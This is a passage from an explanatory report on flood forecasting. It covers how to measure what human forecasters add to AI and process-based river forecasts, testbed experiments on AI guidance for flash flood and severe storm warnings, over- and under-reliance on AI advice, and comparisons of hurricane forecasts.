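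Rainfall is the most obvious difference between the studies, but it makes their disagreement harder to explain. Knowing the future rain should help a model most at long lead times. Yet the models in California had this information and still did worse than the forecasts they were compared with, while the network in the other study outperformed its comparison forecasts without it.

**Differences between the models** are a more promising explanation. Ghosh and colleagues found that in all 14 basins their network beat an LSTM that used recent flow, so a result for one type of machine learning may not hold for another. When only two years of real records were available, training the network on a process-based model's simulations before training it on those records raised its mean score from 0.58 to 0.77. Machine-learning models that haven't been trained on simulations might do worse on rivers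 with short records.

The region probably matters too. The network's advantage over the LSTM was largest in cold, dry basins and in those where little of the rain reaches the river. A model needs a long memory in such places because snow that falls in December can cause a flood in April. In much of California, floods come from winter storms on steep ground, so a long memory may help less there.

The baseline also differs between the 13 US river forecast centres, which have different rivers, models and staff. In the Midwest, the unadjusted model's scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.81. The official forecast is harder to beat where the underlying model is good.

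The results at short lead times may not conflict, because a test with six-hour steps could miss an advantage that lasts only an hour or two. The AI could be best for the next hour and the forecaster for the rest of the day, while the best choice after that depends on the river and the model. Researchers could check this by running both types of model on both sets of rivers with the same rainfall.

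### Trying 245 combinations of edits

Zhu and colleagues doubted that forecasters' adjustments systematically improve forecasts, and they studied the adjustments themselves rather than the finished forecasts. They used high-water events from 1991 to 2018 on four small rivers in the Ohio Valley. Two of the rivers had 423 and 314 events, but the other two had only 19 and 9. The river with the most events averaged about 16 a year, so most of them can't have been serious floods.

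For each event, the Ohio River Forecast Center's process-based model ran from six starting times, the earliest about 30 hours before the peak. Each time, the researchers tried seven rainfall amounts, five levels of soil moisture and seven shapes of the unit hydrograph, the curve that sets how quickly runoff reaches the gauge. That makes 7 × 5 × 7 = 245 combinations, one of which left everything unchanged. They then looked for the combination with the smallest error in the flood peak:

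- percentage error = |predicted peak − observed peak| / observed peak × 100

On North Fork Little Beaver Creek, the unedited rainfall was part of the best combination in more than 70 per cent of winter cases at the shortest lead time. The best rainfall setting varied more in summer, probably because local thunderstorms are hard to measure. Making the soil wetter rarely helped, though making it drier sometimes did in summer. Moving the flood peak earlier or smoothing the curve sometimes helped. Even fewer edits helped on the Tygart Valley River.

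No edit consistently beat the unedited model. Zhu and colleagues advise forecasters in the region not to change these settings in winter, and suggest that better calibration or rainfall data would help more.

But they simulated every possible setting and did not score the choices forecasters actually made. Suppose the best summer edit is to raise the rainfall in four floods out of ten, cut it in three and leave it alone in three. No fixed rule would work well, so a researcher would find no systematic improvement. A forecaster who could tell from the radar which kind of storm was coming might still improve seven of the ten forecasts, while one guessing would make many of them worse. A researcher couldn't tell these two forecasters apart using the simulations.

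The design also left out some of the situations in which a forecaster might help most. The model received observed rainfall for the hours after each starting time, so the test couldn't show whether an edit would compensate for a bad rainfall forecast. Tran and colleagues explain the Californian forecasters' success by this kind of compensation. The researchers also chose rivers with little human influence, which excluded most of the benefit a forecaster could get from phoning a dam operator. The mildest rainfall edits were a cut of a half and an increase of at least a half. If the ideal correction was 15 per cent, the unedited rainfall would often give the best result because it was the closest option.

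### Scoring the edits forecasters really made

The Ohio centre had already evaluated some real edits by its forecasters. UCAR's *Techniques in Hydrologic Forecast Verification*, a training course, describes a test on 18 river basins from August 2007 to August 2009. The centre produced four versions of each forecast, with and without a rainfall forecast and, in each case, with and without the forecasters' run-time modifications. A fifth version assumed that the river would stay at its current level.

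That last version had the largest errors, and the two with a rainfall forecast had the smallest. The benefit of including the rainfall forecast far outweighed any effect of the modifications. The rainfall forecasts mostly covered only the first 24 hours, but they improved river forecasts several days ahead.

The test is valuable because it used real edits and had about 4,400 pairs of forecasts and observations at each lead time for each group of six basins. But those pairs come from the whole period, and a river is rarely in flood. If forecasters make small, harmless edits on 350 ordinary days and valuable ones on the other 15, the average over the year will show almost no improvement. The centre's rainfall forecasts may also contain human judgement, since forecasters can adjust the national forecast before using it. This test would not measure any improvement to the river forecast that came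 from those adjustments.

### The comparison nobody has made here

The Ohio test compared a process-based model with and without a person's edits. The studies by Tran and colleagues and by McEachran and colleagues compared a person using a process-based model with an AI working alone. None of these studies tested a person working with an AI, which is the arrangement a service will have if it adopts AI and keeps its forecasters.

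It is tempting to fill the gap by arithmetic. Take some invented average errors in the height of the flood peak:

| | Alone | With a forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Process-based model | 50 cm | 35 cm |
| AI model | 40 cm | ? |

The forecaster takes 15 cm off the process-based model's error. The same reduction would bring the AI's error down to 25 cm only if the two models shared the faults that the forecaster corrected. If most of the 15 cm came from phoning dam operators, and the AI also lacks information about the dams, its error might fall by the full 15 cm. If most of it came from adding water to the process-based model's soil store, which is usually too dry, the AI may already have learned to avoid that error, and the forecaster would have little left to correct.

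The error could even rise above 40 cm, because a forecaster who has spent ten years correcting a model that predicts river levels that are too low may keep raising the forecasts of a model that doesn't. A forecaster's record with the old model is therefore a poor guide to how much they would improve the new model's forecasts.

Nobody edited an AI forecast in the Californian test, so its result doesn't show that AI needs human editing. The network's success after 18 hours doesn't show that forecasters are unnecessary either, because they might have improved its forecast.

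### The before-and-after test

The missing comparison doesn't need a complicated experiment. A service can save each AI forecast before and after the forecaster works on it, and score both:

1. Software saves the AI forecast and its inputs before the forecaster sees them.
2. The forecaster edits the forecast or leaves it alone, and the software saves the official version with the time.
3. The software reruns the AI with the data available at that moment.
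4. After the event, the service scores all three forecasts against the same gauge readings.

The third step prevents the forecaster from getting credit for newer data. Suppose that at 06:00 the AI predicts a peak of 3.2 m, at 07:30 the forecaster raises the prediction to 3.8 m, and the river then peaks at 3.9 m. The error fell from 70 cm to 10 cm, but if the AI would have predicted 3.7 m at 07:30 because the latest gauge reading was higher, the forecaster reduced the error by only 10 cm.

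The software should also save the forecasts that nobody changed. Otherwise the service will know how well its forecasters edit but not how often they overlooked a bad forecast. The service needs to set the flood thresholds and the allowance for timing errors in advance, so that nobody can choose rules that make the forecasters or the software look better.

Editing a forecast normally doesn't change the river, so the service can score both the original and edited forecasts against every flood, without leaving forecasts for half of its rivers unedited as a comparison. Rivers with dams can be an exception, because an operator may release water early after seeing the official forecast. If that lowers the peak, an edited forecast that was correct when issued will look too high.

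The National Weather Service's *Towards Standard Verification Strategies For Operational Hydrologic Forecasting* (2009) set out a similar test for process-based models. A team with members from all 13 river forecast centres recommended scoring river-level forecasts with and without the changes forecasters make while preparing them. The team wanted to show forecasters how much value they add and to find useful edits that software could copy. Several of the team's rules would work well for an AI forecast.

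If a forecaster changes a model's internal state on Monday, Tuesday's "unedited" forecast already contains that change. To keep earlier edits out of the comparison, the team started both the edited and unedited forecasts from the state saved five days earlier. With an AI model, a service could keep a second copy running that never receives edits.

**The treatment of planned adjustments affects what the test measures.** The team included adjustments that forecasters make in advance, such as those for regulated rivers, in both versions, so the test measures the value of judgement on the day. To measure the value of employing forecasters at all, a service should leave out of the AI-only version anything that software couldn't have obtained without them.

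To separate errors in the weather forecast from errors in the river model, the team proposed scoring river forecasts made only from observed inputs and river forecasts that also used weather forecasts, each with and without the edits. If an edit helps only when the model uses the weather forecast, the forecaster may be correcting the weather forecast rather than the river model, and a better weather forecast could make that edit unnecessary.

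Each lead time and type of condition should be scored separately. An average over 96 hours could hide the fact that a forecaster improves forecasts for the first 12 hours and worsens them afterwards. The team also suggested reporting separate results for different seasons and for river levels above flood stage, with the number of cases beside every score.

The test measures how much a forecaster improves or worsens an AI forecast. It can't show what that person would have predicted without the AI, or whether a better forecast leads to better decisions about whether to warn. Answering those questions requires experiments in which people make warning decisions with and without AI guidance.

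### Forty floods

Suppose a service runs this test until its rivers have flooded 40 times. It counts a forecast as an alert if the predicted level passes the flood threshold.

| | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Hit rate | False alarm ratio | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI forecast | 30 | 10 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 30/60 = 0.50 |
| After editing | 32 | 8 | 12 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 32/52 = 0.62 |

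The forecasters seem to have improved every measure here. They found two more floods, removed eight false alarms and raised the critical success index (CSI) from 0.50 to 0.62. Most of that rise comes from removing false alarms. The extra hits alone would have raised the index to 32/60, or 0.53, while removing the false alarms alone would have raised it to 30/52, or 0.58.

The two extra hits could easily be luck. If forecasters had no skill, their edits would be as likely to turn a hit into a miss as a miss into a hit. If those edits changed the result for only two floods, both changes would be improvements a quarter of the time.

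You can't tell from the totals how many results the forecasters changed. They may have rescued the forecasts for five floods that the AI missed and spoiled the forecasts for three that it caught, which also makes two extra hits. Unskilled forecasters who changed eight results would do at least that well about 36 per cent of the time. A service should therefore report rescued and spoiled forecasts separately. The three spoiled forecasts are also worth studying, because in each case the AI would have correctly alerted people and a forecaster removed the alert.

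The drop in false alarms is harder to attribute to chance. If the forecasters removed eight false alarms and added none, unskilled edits would do as well only once in 256 tries. If they removed 12 and added four, unskilled edits would do at least as well about 4 per cent of the time.

The increase in hits is less certain than the reduction in false alarms, but it is worth more. At the earlier example's values of €450,000 per flood found and €50,000 per false alarm avoided, the two extra hits are worth €900,000 and the eight avoided false alarms €400,000. So more than two thirds of the forecasters' apparent value depends on two floods.

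The floods may not be independent, either. One storm can cause floods at six gauges in a night, and a single decision to raise the forecast rainfall can change all six river forecasts. If the eight false alarms all came from one storm that veered away, the forecasters made only one good decision. The service should count storms as well as floods, and check whether the result holds without the largest storm.

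Including more floods in the test would help, but collecting enough could take years. Suppose edits really do turn misses into hits for 7.5 per cent of floods and hits into misses for 2.5 per cent, raising the hit rate by five percentage points, as in the table. A service would need roughly 300 floods for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that improvement by the usual statistical standard. A region with 30 gauges that each flood twice a year would take five years to record that many, and longer if the same storms flood many gauges.

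The service can learn faster by also measuring how close each forecast came to the actual peak, because a hit-or-miss score treats a forecast 1 cm below the threshold the same as one 2 m below it. Suppose editing brought the predicted peak closer to the actual one in 28 of the 40 floods and moved it further away in 12. If the floods were independent and edits were equally likely to help or hurt, a result at least this good would occur less than 1 per cent of the time. The service could then be fairly confident that editing improves its forecasts of the peak, even while the effect on hits remained unclear.

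Pooling results from several rivers also provides more cases, but it can hide a river where forecasters' edits make the forecasts worse. The National Weather Service team advised looking at each basin first and combining only those that behave alike. The Ohio centre did this by grouping its 18 basins according to how quickly they respond to rain.

### Services that have kept score

The Ohio records show that a forecasting centre can run such a comparison for two years alongside its normal work, but the practice doesn't seem to have become routine in the United States. Eleven years after the verification team's recommendations, Zhu and colleagues wrote that the river forecast centres had not systematically collected and analysed data on how forecasters use their most common edits. Without those data, the researchers couldn't compare their 245 combinations with what forecasters would have chosen.

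CNR, the power company that runs the hydroelectric plants on the French part of the Rhône, has also tried to measure what its forecasters add. *Apport de l'expertise dans la prévision hydro-météorologique opérationnelle* (2019) describes how the company used several scores, including the error in peak flow, to evaluate the gain from expert review in a January 2018 flood and several others. It concludes that expertise undeniably improves forecasts that give a single value, but leaves open whether this will still be true of probabilistic forecasts. CNR was assessing its own staff, and luck could easily have affected results from so few floods.

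Weather forecasting has used this kind of scoring for longer. Novak and colleagues used several years of records from the US Weather Prediction Center to assess how much its forecasters improved on the output of weather models. River services can use the same method, but floods provide far fewer useful cases than daily temperature or rainfall.

All of these records concern conventional models. A service about to try an AI model can do better by saving the unedited and edited versions of every forecast from the first day of the trial, because nobody can reliably reconstruct an unedited forecast years later if the model and its inputs have changed. The service should also tell forecasters what the scores are for. If managers use them to rank individuals, the safest choice for forecasters is to leave the AI forecast unedited, and the service will learn very little about what they could have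 added.

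## Testing whether people with AI guidance issue better warnings

A service can score every river forecast before and after a person edits it. But an officer makes each warning decision only once, so nobody can know what that officer would have decided without the AI's advice. To estimate the effect of the advice, researchers have to give it to some forecasters, withhold it from others and compare the results. They have come closest to doing this in US testbeds, which are simulated forecasting offices.

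### How a testbed works

In a testbed, working forecasters use experimental tools to issue warnings that never reach the public. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the agency that includes the National Weather Service, organised the main testbed series for flash floods, HMT-Hydro, in Norman, Oklahoma. According to *The HMT Multi-Radar Multi-Sensor Hydro Experiment* (2017), the performance of US flash flood warnings had generally stagnated in recent years.

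Forecasters usually came for a week. They learned the tools on Monday and then acted as a national office that could issue warnings anywhere in the 48 contiguous states. Later, they compared their warnings with flood reports and with the official warnings for the same storms. Some years also included replays, in which forecasters worked through data from a past storm as if it were live.

The test conditions differed from a real night shift. The organisers preferred applicants with an interest in research, and live shifts took place in the afternoon and early evening. When forecasters found one replay tiring, the organisers shortened it by an hour. Forecasters did not have to take calls from a mayor, and false alarms had no consequences, which may have made them more willing to warn. These conditions could make new tools look better than they would on a real night shift, although the forecasters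 were also using unfamiliar tools in unfamiliar places, which could have the opposite effect.

### Flash flood warnings from 2014 to 2019

Most of the guidance in HMT-Hydro was not machine learning. Its main system, FLASH, compared radar rainfall estimates with the amount needed to cause a flood and with historical extremes. It also fed the estimates into process-based models.

Clark and Gourley (2015), in *The 2014 Multi-Radar/Multi-Sensor (MRMS) HWT-Hydro Testbed Experiment*, report on the first year, when 17 forecasters issued 153 experimental warnings. The comparison with official warnings depended heavily on who had looked for floods, and where. These are the critical success index scores for three sources of flood reports:

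| Source of flood reports | Official warnings | Experimental warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Reports collected by local weather offices | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| *Storm Data*, an official record | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Phone survey | 0.20 | 0.45 |

Local offices look for floods in the places they have warned, so their reports favour the official warnings. The phone survey had the opposite bias, because students called homes in or near the areas covered by experimental warnings.

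Smith, Gourley and colleagues (2015), in a poster on the same experiment, blame the lower scores on the availability of reports and the forecasters' lack of local knowledge, not on the tools. Clark and Gourley add that as few as two people sometimes covered the whole country. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment couldn't test them because no group worked under the same conditions without the tools.

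Forecasters issued 78 experimental warnings in 2016, and the effect on lead time was modest. *The 2016 Multi-Radar/Multi-Sensor (MRMS) HMT-Hydro Testbed Experiment* (Gourley and Martinaitis, 2017) compared experimental and official warnings for 25 isolated events. The experimental warning came earlier in 14 of them, including five where it came at least 40 minutes earlier, and the average gain over all 25 was six minutes. But forecasters generally rated the areas covered by their own warnings as less accurate than those covered by the official ones.

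Thirteen participants issued 83 live warnings in NOAA's 2019 HMT-Hydro experiment. The *2019 HMT-Hydro Experiment Final Report* (2019) lists 12 that came earlier than the official warnings, by an average of 26.5 minutes. This average doesn't measure the tools' overall effect, because it leaves out warnings that came at the same time as the official ones or later.

The 2019 replays are more informative. Eleven forecasters worked through three storms from 2018 using the Warn-on-Forecast System, a set of physics-based weather forecasts that updates every half hour. FLASH used the system's rainfall forecasts to estimate the chance of flooding up to three hours ahead.

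| | Official warnings | Experimental warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 7 | 52 |
| Misses | 1 | 18 |
| False alarms | 1 | 33 |
| Hit rate | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| False alarm ratio | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Critical success index | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Average lead time | 23 minutes | 44 minutes |

The experimental counts are larger because they combine the warnings of all 11 forecasters. For every ten hits, the experimental warnings had about three or four misses and six false alarms, while the official warnings had between one and two of each. The lead times include only the hits, so warnings that came too late didn't lower the average. The report's text also gives a shorter experimental lead time of 38 minutes.

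Results varied a lot between places. In Baltimore, all ten forecasters with recorded results issued warnings before the first flash flood report, an average of 72 minutes ahead. The official warning came five minutes before the report. In Black Hawk County, Iowa, five of the 11 forecasters issued no warning for the place that flooded.

Rainfall forecasts probably helped people warn earlier but also led to more errors. However, the forecasters knew the organisers had chosen these storms for a flood experiment, and this knowledge could have made them quicker to warn. A fair test would have included a second group working through the same replays without the rainfall forecasts.

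### Which guidance came before false alarms

Ten forecasters issued 57 live warnings in 2018, and local offices' reports confirmed a flash flood in only 14 cases. For each warning, the forecasters recorded which product had mainly led them to issue it (NOAA, *2018 HMT-Hydro Experiment Final Report*, 2018).

| Main guidance | Warnings | Confirmed | Unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that someone reports a flash flood | 25 | 4 | 21 |
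| Chance that flow passes a low threshold | 29 | 9 | 20 |
| Chance that flow passes a medium threshold | 3 | 1 | 2 |

More false alarms followed the first product than any other. It used logistic regression, a simple statistical method, to turn the model's predicted flow into a probability. That probability averaged 87.5 per cent for confirmed warnings and 90.5 per cent for unconfirmed ones, so a high value did little to help forecasters tell the two apart.

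Forecasters noticed that the product's probabilities were too high. When they lowered a probability, they cut it from 91 to 69 per cent on average, but reports confirmed only 16 per cent of the product's warnings. They considered the low-threshold product too cautious, and when they raised its probability, they moved it from about 48 to 73 per cent, but reports confirmed only 31 per cent of the warnings based on it. Some real floods must have gone unreported, but the forecasters' corrections probably made the low-threshold product's probabilities less accurate.

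Reports confirmed nine of the 24 warnings in which forecasters kept the product's probability and five of the 33 in which they changed it. This doesn't prove that the changes did harm, because forecasters may have changed the probability more often in doubtful cases. The figures also cover only cases in which forecasters issued a warning, so they don't include false alarms that forecasters prevented by deciding not to warn.

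The 2016 experiment had a clearer example of machine learning, a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Developers trained it on a global weather model's output and past flash flood reports. Most forecasters saw little value in it. It had some skill when a large weather system caused the flooding, but much less with small storms, which were more common. Gourley and Martinaitis weren't surprised, because the tool contained no hydrology. The forecasters' scepticism seems reasonable, although the experiment didn't measure whether ignoring the tool improved their warnings.

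### Severe storms

The nearest evidence on AI guidance comes from forecasts of tornadoes, hail and damaging wind, though some of the earlier work tested automation more generally. In a 2014 testbed, forecasters tried replacing fixed warnings with probabilities for each hazard. Karstens, Stumpf and colleagues (2015) found in *Evaluation of a Probabilistic Forecasting Methodology for Severe Convective Weather* that the forecasters adapted quickly and produced the forecasts in time. In 2015, forecasters could accept, reject or partly override a first guess from software, according to a conference presentation by Karstens, Stumpf and colleagues (2016).

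*Development of a Human-Machine Mix for Forecasting Severe Convective Events* (2018) covers four years of this work and four levels of automation. Forecasters used the first guesses more each year as the software and guidance improved. The paper concludes that earning forecasters' trust still requires better guidance and displays. Greater use is a weak measure of success, though, since forecasters may accept more first guesses because they are better or because accepting them is easier.

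A 2022 experiment came closer to the comparison flood services need. Flora, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Usefulness of Machine Learning Severe Weather Guidance*, randomly assigned participants to two groups. Both could use the Warn-on-Forecast System, but only one had machine-learning estimates of the chance that each storm would produce a tornado, large hail or severe wind. Each group had two National Weather Service forecasters and four to six other participants, many of them researchers. Participants could change groups during the week.

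For five weeks, the groups drew maps of the probability of each hazard for two one-hour periods in the afternoon. Flora and colleagues then compared the maps with storm reports. They also checked whether the probabilities were reliable. If forecasters give many places a 30 per cent chance of hail, about 30 per cent of those places should get hail.

The Weather Service forecasters with AI guidance had the most reliable maps for all three hazards. For wind and hail, they did 20 to 25 per cent better than their colleagues without AI on a score that rewards detecting events without raising false alarms. For tornadoes the improvement was over 50 per cent, but there were few tornadoes. The other participants with AI did about as well as or better than the Weather Service forecasters without it.

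The AI guidance sometimes led people to widen a forecast and sometimes to narrow it. On 3 May, it highlighted a wind threat in north-west Ohio where the ordinary guidance showed only a weak signal. The forecasters with AI drew an area nearly ten times as large as the one drawn by the group without it, and their area matched the reports better. On 26 May, the group without AI drew an area about six times as large as the other group's, while one forecaster with AI picked out a small area that fitted the reports well.

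The AI group's workload didn't seem to fall. Its members said they looked at more weather products than the other group did, perhaps to check surprising AI output. This extra checking could itself have improved their maps, so the AI guidance may not be the only reason their maps were better. The researchers also trusted the other group not to open the AI page, which its members could access.

Participants could click on a storm to see how five of its features compared with those of past severe storms. Some said these explanations helped them understand the AI, while others barely used them or complained of too much information. Everyone who had the AI guidance also had access to the explanations, so the scores can't show whether the explanations improved the forecasts.

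### Two ways oversight can fail

An officer may accept bad advice (over-reliance) or reject good advice (under-reliance). Flora and colleagues suspect that some of their participants trusted the AI too much, because they were keen on new tools and varied widely in forecasting experience. Under-reliance may have occurred in the 2019 flood replays, where some forecasters used the rainfall forecasts to warn early but others hesitated where little rain had fallen yet. Waiting can be sensible, but it gives up the early warning that is the main benefit of a good rainfall forecast.

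Suppose software advises two officers whether to warn in each of 100 storms, and its advice is right in 80 of them.

| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts right advice | 79 | 65 |
| Rejects right advice | 1 | 15 |
| Accepts wrong advice | 19 | 5 |
| Rejects wrong advice | 1 | 15 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 80 |

Both officers make 80 correct decisions, the same number as the software alone. Officer A accepts 95 per cent of the software's wrong advice and adds almost nothing to its performance. Officer B catches most of the software's errors but makes as many new ones. Officer A may need more time, better independent information or practice with faulty advice, while Officer B may need to learn when the software tends to be right. If the service only counts correct decisions, it won't see that they need different help.

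**Over-reliance** is hard to find in a warning log because the officer accepts the software's advice without changing it. Approvals within a few seconds are a clue, especially when a gauge reading on the screen contradicted the forecast. Accepting wrong advice as often as right advice is a stronger sign. The service also has to include floods for which the software gave no alert, since accepting the lack of an alert can be over-reliance too.

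**Under-reliance** leaves more evidence in the log, including cancelled alerts that were followed by floods and long waits between an alert and the warning. An officer who keeps asking for one more gauge reading can warn too late without ever formally rejecting the advice.

One flood doesn't prove that an officer was wrong to reject an alert, because the chance of a flood may have been below the threshold for warning. The service needs to look at many similar cases and judge each decision by what the officer could have known.

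Live records also can't show whether an officer agreed with the software independently or simply followed it. In training replays, officers can write down a decision before seeing the advice and then decide again afterwards. Doing this in a real flash flood could take too much time.

### When people and AI do better together

The best-known review of experiments on people working with AI is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). It pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of people alone or AI alone.

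Whether people and AI together beat the better of the two alone depended on which was more accurate. When identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the combination 69 per cent. People who are better at a task may also be better at judging when to trust the AI. Combinations also tended to do worse than the better of the two alone when the task was to make a decision, and did better when it was to create something.

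Issuing a warning is a decision, so the average result is discouraging for having people approve AI warnings. But most of the experiments didn't give people a separate source of information, such as a phone line to a dam operator. An officer with information the software lacks has a better chance of improving on its advice.

The experiments in the review date from 2020 to mid-2023, but more recent work suggests that the problem remains with stronger models. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases. The median score was 76 per cent for those who could use the language model GPT-4 and 74 per cent for those who couldn't. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

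The severe storm experiment compared people who had AI with people who didn't, a comparison in which the review found that AI usually helps. Flora and colleagues didn't compare the participants' maps with maps made by AI alone, so their results support giving AI to forecasters but don't show that the forecasters improved on the AI.

For river floods, whether the forecaster or the AI performs better may depend on lead time. Official forecasters outperformed McEachran and colleagues' neural network at lead times up to 12 to 18 hours, and the network did better beyond that. If the pattern in the review holds, the forecaster's judgement is more likely to improve a combined forecast in the first few hours and more likely to harm it later. Nobody has tested this with flood warnings.

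### Hurricane forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Hurricanes allow a more direct comparison between experts and AI, because the US National Hurricane Center publishes official forecasts of each storm's track and strength. In an early analysis that Ars Technica reported in November 2025, Google DeepMind's AI model regularly beat the official track forecasts for that year's Atlantic season. It also beat the leading consensus forecasts, which combine several models.

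That result is striking because the centre's specialists can draw on many models as well as their own experience. However, an official forecast has to serve more purposes than a model run. If specialists moved the predicted landfall every time a model changed, towns might start and stop evacuations needlessly. A steadier forecast could be more useful even if its average error were slightly larger.

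eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that the centre began using AI models in its operations in late June 2025 and added DeepMind's to some of its consensus forecasts in 2026. Dan Brown, the centre's operations chief, named DeepMind's model and the centre's own, HCCA, among the best-performing aids for predicting track and intensity. He also said AI models predicted the track of Hurricane Isaias quite well in October 2026.

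Brown warned that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next. Specialists decide which models best capture a storm, blend them, and use live aircraft and satellite data to work out the storm's current structure. Brown believes this makes the specialist "more important than ever". This account is reasonable, but it doesn't measure how much specialists contribute. The Atlantic season ended on 30 November, and the centre usually takes months to publish a full comparison of forecast errors. Comparing official forecasts with AI models will also become a poorer test of people against machines as the official forecasts draw more on AI.

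### From storms to floods

The severe storm experiment is most relevant to flash floods, because both require forecasters to interpret fast-changing storms within an hour or two. But the participants drew probability maps and didn't have to decide whether to wake a town with an alert. Flooding also depends on what happens to the rain after it lands, and a storm model may not represent blocked culverts or saturated ground.

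Hurricane forecasting is more like forecasting a large river, because specialists have days to compare models and can update their forecasts many times. They also get much more practice than most flood forecasters, because they issue a series of forecasts for each storm and an active season has many storms.

None of these testbed experiments or hurricane comparisons measured whether human oversight reduced deaths or damage. The testbeds couldn't, because nobody outside them received the warnings. The trial in Bihar measured households' actions and spending on illness, but not the effect of having officers review the alerts.

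### A testbed for flood services

A flood service could run a better test with its own officers and past storms. Each officer would work through some storms with AI advice and some without it, and different officers would get the advice for different storms. The software would also generate a decision for every storm by applying a threshold the service had set in advance. The service could then compare the decisions of officers alone, AI alone and officers with AI.

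The replays should include quiet nights and storms that nearly caused a flood, so that officers don't expect a flood every time. In some replays, the AI's advice should be wrong, including by failing to give an alert. Researchers should look for evidence of flooding as thoroughly outside the warned areas as inside them, to avoid the problem that affected the 2014 scores. A few sessions should take place in the early morning, with the phone calls and other duties of a real shift.

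Twenty officers working through 24 storms would make 480 decisions, but the service would still have evidence from only 24 storms. If the AI happened to do well on those, adding more officers wouldn't correct the result. Using more storms would be better, even if each officer saw only some of them.

To study damage, the service would need to change how it issues real warnings. It could introduce human review on some rivers before others, in random order, and compare insurance claims and rescues after floods of similar size. Deaths are too rare on most rivers for such a trial to detect a difference, so the service would also need to record how many people received the warning and moved to safety before the water arrived.
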